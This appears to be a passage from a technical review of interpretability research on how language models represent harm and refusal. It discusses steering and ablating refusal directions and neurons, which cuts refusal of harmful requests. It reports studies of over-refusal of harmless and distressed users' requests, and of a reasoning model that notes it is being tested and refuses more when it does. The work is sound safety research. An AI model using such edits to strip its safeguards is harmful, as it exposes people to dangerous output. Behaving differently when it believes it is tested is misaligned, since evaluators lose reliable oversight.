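The instruction token differs from prompt to prompt, which can distort a contrast taken there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings along a harm direction taken at that position. If most harmful prompts end without punctuation and most benign prompts end with full stops, a contrast at the instruction token will include the effect of the full stop. The template token is the same for every prompt, so this can't happen there directly.

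The separation between the two directions also depends on the model. *HARC* (2026) compares harm and refusal directions across five families of instruction-tuned models. Directions taken from the prompt were most distinct in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen, while those taken from the model's response were distinct in all five families.

### A follow-up on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated parts of this work on newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harm direction at the instruction token was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction further downstream, with a cosine of 0.16. When both directions were taken at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, but this is weak evidence about the model because the two contrasts used overlapping prompts. Reblitz-Richardson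 calls the comparison close to tautological. Within the model's written reasoning, where the contrasts overlapped less, the cosine was 0.49.

The low cosine between positions also doesn't by itself show that the directions represent different things, because activations at two different tokens may represent the same information along different directions. The evidence for that claim has to come from steering results like those from the question task.

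Reblitz-Richardson ran a version of that task and counted how many replies changed from one judgment to the opposite. Steering along the harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially changed 23%, but in a stricter test that matched the length of the vectors and included a random direction as a control, it reversed no judgments and shifted replies slightly towards "safe". The causal claim therefore rests on the Qwen model. The Llama-3.1 result doesn't refute the earlier finding on Llama 3, a different model, but it makes the missing random control there more worrying.

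The paper's main experiment tests what information feeds into refusal in OLMo-3-7B. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly, and used activation patching to replace part of one request's activation with its value from the other. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far the model's activation moved along a refusal direction and along a second direction that tracks moral judgment, meaning whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of something.

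A full patch carries over everything that differs between the two requests. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to a "moral subspace", the directions that best separate morally loaded text from neutral text, and widened this subspace from 1 direction to 16. The table shows what share of the full patch's effect each restricted patch reproduced.

| Directions in the patch | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
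|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding directions to the subspace keeps increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. Patching only the harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, and patching random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on perceived harm and uses little of the wider moral information that moral judgment uses.

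The contrast between the two columns is uncertain. With 42 pairs of requests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle the matter. Even if the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect on refusal, the experiment doesn't identify what accounts for the other two thirds. The experiment also measures movement along a refusal direction rather than counting refusals.

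The other models did not all show OLMo's pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to draw on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with the moral subspace reproducing 0.54 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction alone 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to say which pattern it fits. For GPT-OSS, the evidence is only correlational. Even with identical prompts, then, a harm contrast could capture a good part of what drives refusal in one model and miss much of it in another.

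Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations at the template token, where the refusal decision appears, varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models, compared with more than 30 at the tokens of the request. In so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap by chance. In OLMo, directions known to carry moral content had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.47 with the rest of the moral subspace at that token, while random directions with matching statistics reached 0.557. A small overlap between refusal and morality at that token therefore can't show that they are unrelated, because a moral direction would also score low.

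### Contrasts between refused and answered prompts

How well a behaviour contrast isolates refusal depends on which prompts go into it.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Refused against answered, all prompts | nothing | harm, since most refused prompts are harmful |
| Refused against answered, harmful only | the harm label | severity, vagueness, type of harm |
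| Refused against answered, harmless only | the harm label | alarming words, apparent danger |
| Harmful against harmless, refused only | the model's behaviour | topic, phrasing, source |
| One request in two wordings | the task and its harm | whatever the wording changes |

The comparison among refused prompts is a useful check because the resulting direction should represent harm but not refusal. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a direction, taken at the template token, could fail to induce refusal effectively. We would expect this if the part of an ordinary contrast that induces refusal at that token represents refusal rather than harm.

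Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, combined two of these comparisons to try to reduce over-refusal. They took 512 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and trained probes on half of the set to distinguish refused from answered requests. At the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.988 at the end of the user's message and 0.998 at the final token before the reply. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.981 and 0.990. Refusal was thus slightly easier to predict at the later token, as Zhao and colleagues' account would suggest, but already highly predictable at the earlier one.

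Much of this accuracy could come from detecting harm. In Miao and colleagues' validation set, Llama refused about 17% of the harmless requests and answered none of the harmful ones. If the training half was similar, about 85% of the refused requests were harmful and none of the answered ones were, so the two sets of labels nearly coincided. A classifier that used only the harm label would have an AUROC of about 0.93. The probe did better, so it had learned something beyond the harm label, but that may not be refusal. A probe that measured how dangerous a request *looks* would also rank alarming harmless requests above bland ones, and models tend to refuse the alarming ones.

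The steering results were correspondingly mixed. Moving Llama's activations along the probe's direction raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, while a random direction lowered it to 15.6%. In Qwen3, the probe's direction raised the rate from 6.3% to 8.9%, as did a random direction. The probe's direction increased Qwen3's refusal margin by 0.41, compared with 0.26 for the random direction, but didn't produce more refusals. Steering worked better when Miao and colleagues restricted it to a subspace spanned by 32 SAE features chosen for their alignment with the probe's direction. Refusal rates then rose to 32.8% in Llama and 11.7% in Qwen3, compared with 17.7% and 9.4% for random subspaces.

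In their second comparison, Miao and colleagues put a sentence about the user's state of mind in front of each request, in a calm version and a distressed version. In one pair, for example, the user asks for the same help with a story, but their thoughts are calm in one version and racing in the other. A human evaluator and GPT-4o checked 64 of the pairs and found none in which the added sentence had changed what the user wanted or whether it was harmful.

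Distress made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3. Each pair contains the same request, so differences in topic, dataset and harm cancel, which no comparison between separate lists can guarantee. The drawback is that the difference now includes distress. Llama's refusal of the story request included advice to consider contacting a mental health professional, and that refusal may not involve the same process as a refusal to help with explosives.

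To leave out the emotion itself, Miao and colleagues kept only the change in the 32 refusal-aligned features. These features accounted for 30% of the shift along the refusal direction in Llama and 59% in Qwen3. Subtracting this change at its natural size reduced refusals of distressed harmless requests to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen3. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced them to 19.5% and 21.1%, a difference of less than one percentage point in Llama and about three in Qwen3. Subtracting a greatly amplified version of the change reduced these refusals to 7.3% in both models, which still refused nearly all harmful requests. That may be useful in practice, but Miao and colleagues caution against using the amplified result to measure how much refusal these features cause.

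### Too few cases, and doubtful labels

Well-trained models answer few harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that they refuse are becoming scarce too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models and 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites, reports that the models already answered nearly everything in the older over-refusal suites. The few prompts that a model still refuses are unlikely to be typical of harmless prompts, so a contrast built on them may reflect whatever makes them unusual. Researchers can create more cases, as Miao and colleagues did with distress, but they then have to account for what they added.

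A prompt may also have no fixed behaviour label, because models usually sample their words with some randomness and may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. The *Door-in-the-Face* experiment collected four fresh replies to each refused prompt outside its harmful set, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses eight replies per prompt. If a model refuses three times out of eight, labelling the prompt "answered" leaves out the three refusals. The refusal rate or the refusal margin would be a better label for such prompts.

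Some replies fall between the two labels, and these are especially likely among mismatched cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts a reply as a refusal if it discusses a harmful request but leaves out the actionable details. Another scorer could reasonably call the same reply an answer, which would move the prompt to the other side of the contrast. With hosted models, the provider may also block a request with a separate classifier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* logs those blocks separately, which is sensible because they are not the model's refusals.

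Ordinary scoring errors do far more damage here than their overall rate suggests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports that a classifier trained to detect refusals agreed with human labels on 90% of responses. It caught 92.6% of the refusals and correctly labelled 87.7% of the other replies. Now suppose that a model receives 500 harmful prompts, refuses 475 and answers 25. At those error rates, the classifier would label about 57 replies as answers, of which 35 would really be refusals. The phrase list from the same comparison, which misses far more refusals, would label about 231 replies as answers, and roughly nine in ten of those would be refusals. (The error rates come from a mixed set of responses, and models may refuse plainly harmful requests in more predictable language, so the real damage could be smaller.)

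The phrase list's errors aren't random. It mostly misses refusals in indirect language, so a contrast built on its labels would partly separate blunt refusals from polite ones. Random errors would only weaken the contrast. In this example, they would shrink the difference between the groups that the trained classifier labels refused and answered to a little over a third of its true length, but keep its direction.

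Zhao and colleagues also used a phrase list to identify refusals. Any indirect refusals it missed would have been counted as answered harmful prompts. At the instruction token, these prompts would sit near the refused harmful ones, making the activations appear to follow harm more closely than they do. At the template token, the same mistake would work against their finding, because these prompts would sit near the refused group when the researchers expected them near the answered one. The number of missed refusals is unknown, but even a few could affect the results with groups this small. A researcher can read 57 replies in an afternoon, and for mismatched cases that would probably help more than a slightly better classifier.

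## What interventions on contrast-selected directions and neurons show

Editing the directions or neurons with the largest harm contrasts often changes refusal. Researchers have seen this in many models, so the objections to the harm contrast have to be weighed against how often these edits work.

### How Arditi and colleagues chose their direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a harm contrast at every layer and every template token, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that changed refusal most while leaving the model's output on harmless prompts nearly the same. They excluded the last layers, where an edit might only block the words that open a refusal.

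Citations of the paper often omit this second step, which used an intervention to choose among the candidates that the harm contrast supplied. The step matters because many candidates fail. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most contrast directions were unusable because their side effects were too large.

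Adding the chosen directions made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating them reduced refusal of harmful ones. Ablation barely changed scores on most general benchmarks, so it had not simply damaged the models. The exception was a consistent drop in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

It is less clear what the directions represent. Arditi and colleagues removed from their validation set harmful prompts a model was likely to answer and harmless prompts it was likely to refuse. Harm and refusal therefore coincided in the prompts they used to choose a direction, and they acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger". When they added the direction, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have caused the model to represent yoga as dangerous, or it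 may have triggered the refusal directly, with the model then generating a reason for it.

Another experiment suggests that the direction tracks refusal rather than harm. The researchers gave a small Qwen model harmful requests followed by either a random string or a string that made the model answer. Activations along the direction stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless prompts with the string that made the model answer. The requests were equally harmful in both cases, so the direction followed the model's behaviour. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the template token track refusal, but the result comes from one model and one string.

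### Neurons ranked by the harm contrast

Herring and colleagues suppressed a very small fraction of the MLP neurons in each of eight instruction-tuned models, choosing the neurons only by the size of their harm contrast. Refusal of harmful prompts fell in all eight models, and by more than half in six. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within one percentage point of its original level, and the replies did not become repetitive.

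The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The refusal rates come from a keyword scorer. By that measure, refusal fell by 37 to 68 percentage points in the Llama models, but their compliance scores from a model judge rose by an average of only 6%, compared with 31% for Qwen. Many of the Llama replies may have lost their refusal wording without answering the request.

The baselines are also inconsistent. Herring and colleagues did a second run with fewer prompts for selecting the neurons, and refusal fell by more than half in all eight models. But the unedited Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the test prompts in one run and 43% in the other. The researchers attribute such differences to the selection prompts, which can't affect an unedited model.

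Neither the main text nor the appendices include a random-neuron control. So few random neurons would be unlikely to have as large an effect, but without the comparison, the ranking's contribution is unknown. A layer-matched random control would be the fairest test, because the chosen neurons are concentrated in the last layers, where edits may affect the output more directly.

### The same score in models that rarely refuse

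Herring and colleagues also applied their method to the matching base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. Suppressing or amplifying neurons chosen by the same score changed the content of the output, such as its topic, phrasing or facts, but the researchers report no real change in refusal.

This is direct evidence that a component can separate harmful from benign prompts without controlling refusal. Ranking neurons by their harmful-versus-benign contrast produces a list for any model. A base model was trained on a lot of text about both explosives and baking, so some of its neurons will respond differently to the two. If the model rarely refuses, those neurons can't be producing refusals, however large their contrast.

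The comparison has a floor effect, though, because four of the eight base models refused about 5% of harmful prompts or fewer, so suppression had almost nothing to reduce. In models that refused more often to begin with, suppression did lower the refusal rate, from 35.4% to 21.2% in the largest Qwen base model and from 12.1% to 3.0% in the largest Llama base model. Keyword scoring is also less trustworthy for base models, which tend to continue a prompt rather than reply to it. Amplification avoids the floor effect because it could have created refusals, but the paper illustrates it with only one prompt in two pairs of models.

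The claim that base and instruction-tuned models discriminate *equally* between harmful and benign prompts is even weaker, because Herring and colleagues describe the activation differences in the two models as comparable but give no figures. A better test would be to choose neurons whose harm contrasts match in the two models and measure the refusal margin, which can change even when a model never refuses outright.

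The results also don't show that training gave existing neurons a new function. In the two model pairs the researchers examined closely, only 17 and 28 of the 200 highest-ranked neurons were the same before and after training. The selected neurons were concentrated in late layers in both versions, which the researchers interpret as a structure that training later turns into a refusal mechanism. But neurons selected for naming capital cities or for subject–verb agreement were concentrated there too, possibly because activations are larger in late layers, which would favour those layers in any ranking by raw difference.

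### Directions found by optimisation

A contrast direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that does. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by adjusting a random vector with gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it reduced refusal of harmful requests without changing the output on harmless ones.

The optimised directions produced more refusals of harmless requests than the contrast direction did when added at the same layer and with the same length. On XSTest, they also produced more refusals of unsafe prompts at any given level of over-refusal. Ablating them reduced TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than ablating the contrast direction did. These gains would make sense if the contrast direction mixed refusal with other differences between harmful and benign prompts. But even if it did not, directions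 optimised for particular effects should do well on tests of those effects.

The researchers then looked for whole families of directions. They optimised several orthogonal vectors b₁, b₂, … so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero,

would also control refusal. The set of all such combinations is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

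A cone alone doesn't imply that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction g, and take five orthogonal vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 1/√5 with g, so adding any of them promotes refusal, although only g matters. Ablation is a harder test because, if the refusal signal lies along g, ablating one of the five vectors removes only a fifth of it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their cones mainly by ablation, which makes a single mechanism less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a small reduction may be enough to change a borderline decision.

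They also show that orthogonal directions need not be independent. They optimised a direction orthogonal to the contrast direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. The two are orthogonal within a layer, but later layers compute new values from the edited activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the contrast direction and of one another. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, although the effect shrank with each new direction. Their best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism comes from Gemma 2 2B, where ablating several of these directions together had a larger effect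 than ablating one, whereas combining contrast directions from different layers did not increase the effect.

However, the researchers trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had generated using the contrast direction, so the search may have missed quite different mechanisms. Optimisation also finds directions that *can* change refusal, whether or not the model ordinarily uses them. The researchers found that specially optimised text could shift activations along one of the independent directions, but ordinary prompts may not do so.

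### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues kept the contrast method but varied the reason for refusing. Of their 11 directions, six came from safety and content-policy requests, two from requests that assume abilities or human qualities the model lacks, two from incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one from over-refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to orthogonal. Directions from different samples of the same category typically had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

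The overlap between categories is harder to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions were built with the same pool of benign prompts. If the mean activations for two refusal categories and the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the benign mean to the two refusal means have a cosine of 0.5. Typical cosines near 0.5 could therefore come from the shared benign prompts rather than from a shared refusal mechanism.

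The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unedited model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were mostly similar, but the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and left both rates at about half in Qwen. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between the directions, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was also similar across directions at lower steering strengths.

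The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave. A model judge classified the replies to 25 harmful prompts for each direction. The table shows the most common type of reply for four of the directions.

| Steering direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | inability, 100% | safety, 48% | safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |
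| Requests beyond the model's abilities | inability, 100% | unclear request, 40% | inability, 84% |
| Help with crimes | safety, 88% | safety, 92% | safety, 100% |

The style of refusal depended heavily on the direction in Gemma but less so in Llama, where safety was the most common reason given for refusing under most directions. In both models, counting only refusals would miss most of the difference between directions.

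Ablation showed clearer differences between the categories. Ablating the general safety direction removed most safety refusals and nearly all over-refusal, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in the other categories. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 groups had a broad effect. Any of several directions can therefore be enough to produce a refusal, but different kinds of refusal depend on partly different components.

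Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for those components. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. Steering along the average decoder direction of the top features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects that did not grow steadily with steering strength. A small core of features ranked highly in many categories, while a longer tail of features did so in only one or a few. The core could explain why the directions have such similar effects on refusal rates, and the tail could explain why the refusals differ in style.

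The core may not represent refusal, because the two groups of prompts differed both in harmfulness and in how the model responded. When the researchers had a language model describe the most widely shared features, the descriptions included harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation, which are properties of the prompt. Some features received a harm-related description in one dataset and a description about the model's limitations in another.

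### Refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested whether a direction built from harmful requests also affects refusals of people who are not asking for anything harmful. They gave chat models social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some models often refused. Phi-4-mini refused in response to 21 to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B to 10 to 19%, counting replies that only deferred to other sources of help or failed to engage with the disclosure.

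The researchers built a harm contrast from general instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama. Every prompt in this test was a disclosure, so the direction can't have succeeded merely by recognising harmful requests, though it may have responded to how alarming a post sounded.

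They then edited the two models on sets that contained all the refused disclosures and at most as many answered ones. The table shows the results for Phi on the Reddit posts. "Flagged" replies are those in which a model judge found at least one problem from a published list, which includes inattention and inaccurate information.

| Condition | Explicit refusal | Any refusal | Names the suicide risk | Flagged |
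|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.7% | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Contrast direction ablated | 0.5% | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Random direction ablated | 17.2% | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Clinicians' guidance in the prompt | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 2.9% |

Ablating the harm-fitted direction almost eliminated explicit refusals, while ablating the random direction had little effect. The harm-fitted direction therefore contributes to refusals of requests well outside those the researchers used to build it. In Phi, however, the share of replies that deferred or failed to engage without explicitly refusing rose from 15.6% to 18.1%, so counting only explicit refusals would have overestimated the change. In Llama, ablation removed nearly all refusals of every kind.

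After ablation, flagged replies became more common in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed level in the sixth. In all six, fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm. Ablation may have weakened the models' recognition of danger as well as their tendency to refuse, which would fit a direction that mixes the two. A simpler explanation is that some refusals had mentioned the risk and the replies that replaced them didn't.

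Guidance written with clinicians reduced refusals, flagged replies, and activations along the contrast direction. To test whether the reduction in activations affected refusals, Goel and colleagues applied the average change directly, without the guidance. Phi's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 35.3% to 15.2%. Reversing the change while the guidance was present raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%. Random changes of the same size did not have these effects.

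Changing activations by an amount that a prompt can produce gives better evidence that the model uses them than changing them by an arbitrarily large amount. But the result was less convincing in other tests. On another dataset, reversing the change raised Phi's refusal rate to 47.0%, well above the 37.4% it had with neither guidance nor edits. In Llama, random changes reduced refusals about as much as the guidance-sized change did, and reversing the change under guidance did not restore refusals.

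Even where the direction controlled refusal, most of the improvement in the replies must have come through other changes in the model. When the researchers reversed the change along this direction in Phi under guidance, only 3.7% of the replies to Reddit posts were flagged, compared with 44.7% for the unedited model.

### Neurons selected for another label

Researchers can also change refusal by intervening on components they selected for something else. Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) calls this verbalised evaluation awareness. The researchers selected neurons in QwQ-32B by comparing activations in 147 sentences that expressed this awareness with activations elsewhere in the same reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 sentences contained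 explicit refusal wording, so the comparison was mostly not between refusing and answering.

The researchers replaced the activations of these neurons with their averages from the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped writing that it was being tested, and it also refused less. Doing the same to random neurons matched by layer had little effect on how often it mentioned a test. An obvious interpretation is that the model behaves more safely when it thinks it is being evaluated, and that it refused less because it had lost that awareness.

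The loss of text mentioning a test can't fully explain the drop in refusal. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the edit, replacing the selected neurons' activations still reduced refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. When the researchers edited only the highest-ranked neurons, mentions of a test fell sharply but refusal stayed close to its original level, so the two effects are at least partly separable.

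Feng and colleagues then divided the fall in refusal among three pathways. The edit could remove text about being tested, which the model would otherwise read before answering. It could weaken awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Or it could remove a contribution that the neurons make directly to the refusal direction, whatever the model believes about being tested. To isolate this direct contribution, the researchers repeated the edit while preserving the part of each MLP block's output that lay along the refusal direction. If A is the refusal rate without an edit, B the rate with the ordinary edit and C the rate with the refusal part preserved, then

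B − A = (B − C) + (C − A).

The term B − C measures the direct contribution. The researchers split C − A by whether the model had mentioned a test before the edit.

| Pathway | Share of the fall in refusal |
|---|---|
| Text about being tested | 4–10% at most |
| Direct contribution to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% at most |

The share for text is an upper bound because the edit also weakens unspoken awareness in replies that mention a test. Its confidence intervals include zero. The last share is an upper bound on unspoken awareness because it includes every other internal change. It may also include some direct influence on refusal, since the researchers estimated the refusal direction from a difference of means, which they acknowledge doesn't capture everything that mediates refusal. The estimate of the direct contribution also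 depends on which refusal direction they preserve. With a single direction from one layer, it was 35% or 55%, depending on the size of the edit.

About half of the effect therefore seems to come from neurons that respond to statements about testing and also promote refusal directly. The words that individual neurons promoted also suggest this, since one of the selected neurons promoted "test" and "testing" and another promoted "refuse" and "avoid".

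Suppressing neurons chosen by the harm contrast might reduce refusal because the model no longer recognises a request as harmful, or because these neurons both respond to harmful topics and contribute directly to refusal. Herring and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations, because they measured the change in refusal but not whether the edited models still recognised the requests as harmful.

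## Ranking components by their estimated effect on refusal

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect on refusal, which a harm contrast does not. The experimenter changes the component's activation, runs the rest of the model, and measures how refusal changes. Because each component needs its own run, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first and then patch only the components with the highest estimates.

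### Activation patching on one pair of requests

Take the pair of requests about printing twenty pound notes at home, one asking for passable notes and the other for stage money. Suppose a model refuses the first with a refusal margin of 4 and answers the second with a margin of −6. To find out how much one attention head contributes to that difference, a researcher makes three runs:

1. Run the harmful request and save the head's activation at the last token.
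2. Run the benign request and record its margin, −6.
3. Run the benign request again, replace the head's activation at the last token with the saved one, and let the model recompute everything that depends on it.

If the margin in the third run is −1, the replacement has raised it by 5. Dividing by the gap between the two requests puts the effect on a common scale:

effect = (patched margin − benign margin) / (harmful margin − benign margin) = 5/10 = 0.5.

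A score of 1 would mean that this activation alone gives the benign request the same margin as the harmful request. At a score of 0.5, the margin is −1, which is below zero, so the model still answers. The margin therefore shows partial contributions that a refusal rate would miss.

Patching in the other direction can give a different result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to trigger a refusal. Copying one head's activation from the harmful run into the benign run then causes a refusal, but copying its activation from the benign run into the harmful run doesn't prevent one, because the other head still triggers it.

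### Gradients in place of patches

Attribution patching estimates the same effect without the third run. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the margin, measured in the benign run:

estimated effect = g · (harmful activation − benign activation).

This is the first-order rule from the four-neuron example. The bracketed term is the harm contrast for a single pair, so the attribution score weights that contrast by how strongly the margin responds to it. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

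The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two activations. Suppose a head's activation is a single number, 0 on the benign request and 4 on the harmful one. The margin is flat below 1, rises by 2 per unit between 1 and 3, and is flat above 3. The true effect is 4, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the attribution patching estimate is also zero.

Integrated gradients replaces that single gradient with the average of gradients at several points along the path between the two activations. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. Multiplying this average by the change of 4 gives 4, the correct answer. More points usually give a better estimate, but each needs another forward and backward pass.

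Researchers often move all the components along the path together to save runs, but the resulting scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone. In the earlier case of two neurons that back each other up, integrated gradients along a shared path gives each neuron a score of −0.5. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, so the score is wrong as a prediction of that effect, but it shows that both neurons matter.

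### What each method costs

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. The table shows how many passes through the model it would take to score them all on 256 pairs of requests, with ten points per path for integrated gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm contrast | 512 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 512 | 256 |
| Integrated gradients, shared path | 3,072 | 2,560 |
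| Activation patching | 262,656 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, separate path per head | 2,621,952 | 2,621,440 |

Attribution patching takes almost as little compute as the harm contrast, although its backward pass uses more memory. Direct patching needs about 500 times as many forward passes as either method, and if heads are too coarse a unit, there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to patch instead. Patching separate paths makes little sense at this scale, since patching each head directly takes less compute and gives the exact effect.

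### The connections that carry a steering vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used integrated gradients to find out how a refusal vector acts inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They ran the same prompt with and without steering, so the two runs differed only from the steered layer onwards. They scored each connection from one component's output to a later component's input by how much it contributed to the change in the model's predictions.

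The highest-scoring connections form a candidate circuit. To test it, the researchers steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Just 8 to 11% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of steering's effect on the model's predictions. The remaining connections had almost no effect on their own.

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the harm-contrast vector with two vectors they trained by gradient descent, one to make the desired replies more likely and the other to make them more likely than undesired ones. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections, measured as a percentage of the smaller circuit. Each vector also worked through the circuits found for the others. Random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

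This makes it less surprising that quite different directions can all produce refusals, as Joad and colleagues found. But the researchers applied all three vectors at the same layer and used the contrast vector to generate some of the training replies for the other two. They also studied only refusal. A vector for an unrelated behaviour might act through many of the same connections, and random circuits are too weak a control to rule that out.

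The vector affected what attention heads passed on much more than which tokens they attended to. With ordinary steering, the three models refused 97 to 100% of harmless prompts. Fixing the attention pattern at its unsteered values only reduced this to 86 to 97%. Fixing the information that the heads passed on reduced refusals to 43% in Gemma, 1% in Llama and 51% in Qwen.

These findings describe only steered runs. A harmful request could trigger refusal through other connections. Comparing these circuits with ones found from pairs of harmful and benign requests could test this.

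### Which dimensions of the vector matter

Cheng and colleagues also removed dimensions from the steering vectors to see how much of each vector the effect required. They removed dimensions either at random or by the smallest value in the vector, the smallest average gradient, or the smallest product of value and average gradient, which is the estimated effect. For the contrast vector, ranking dimensions by value is the same as ranking them by harm contrast.

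The table shows how many harmless prompts the models refused when steered with what was left of the contrast vector.

| Model | Dimensions removed | Random | Smallest contrast | Smallest gradient | Smallest estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 53% | 97% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemma | 84% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemma | 95% | 12.5% | 52% | 93.5% | 93% |
| Llama | 52% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
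| Llama | 84% | 22% | 99.5% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Llama | 96% | 3.5% | 34% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 56% | 88% | 98.5% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Qwen | 88% | 5% | 92.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Qwen | 97% | 2% | 57% | 80.5% | 95% |

The harm contrast does about as well as the two gradient-based rankings until more than 80% of the dimensions are gone, and falls behind only when very few remain. Computing gradients would therefore help a lot in finding the few dimensions that matter most, but would add little for a researcher who only wants a moderately sparse vector.

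The comparison somewhat favours the gradient rankings, because the researchers computed them partly on prompts they also used for testing. The gradient rankings had the same advantage on harmful prompts the researchers had not used before, so the overlap is unlikely to explain all of it.

Across their tests, Cheng and colleagues report that randomly removing up to about 40% of a vector's dimensions kept most of its effect. They conclude that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions. Another explanation is that the original vector was stronger than necessary. By the first-order rule, removing 40% of the dimensions at random leaves about 60% of the push on average, which may still be enough for a refusal. The tolerance also varied a lot between vectors. With the preference-trained vector, Gemma still refused 98.5% of harmless prompts after the researchers randomly removed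 81% of the vector's dimensions.

### A constant push towards refusal

Like the harm contrast, patching between a harmful and a benign request cannot detect a component that pushes equally towards refusal on both requests, such as neuron D in the four-neuron example.

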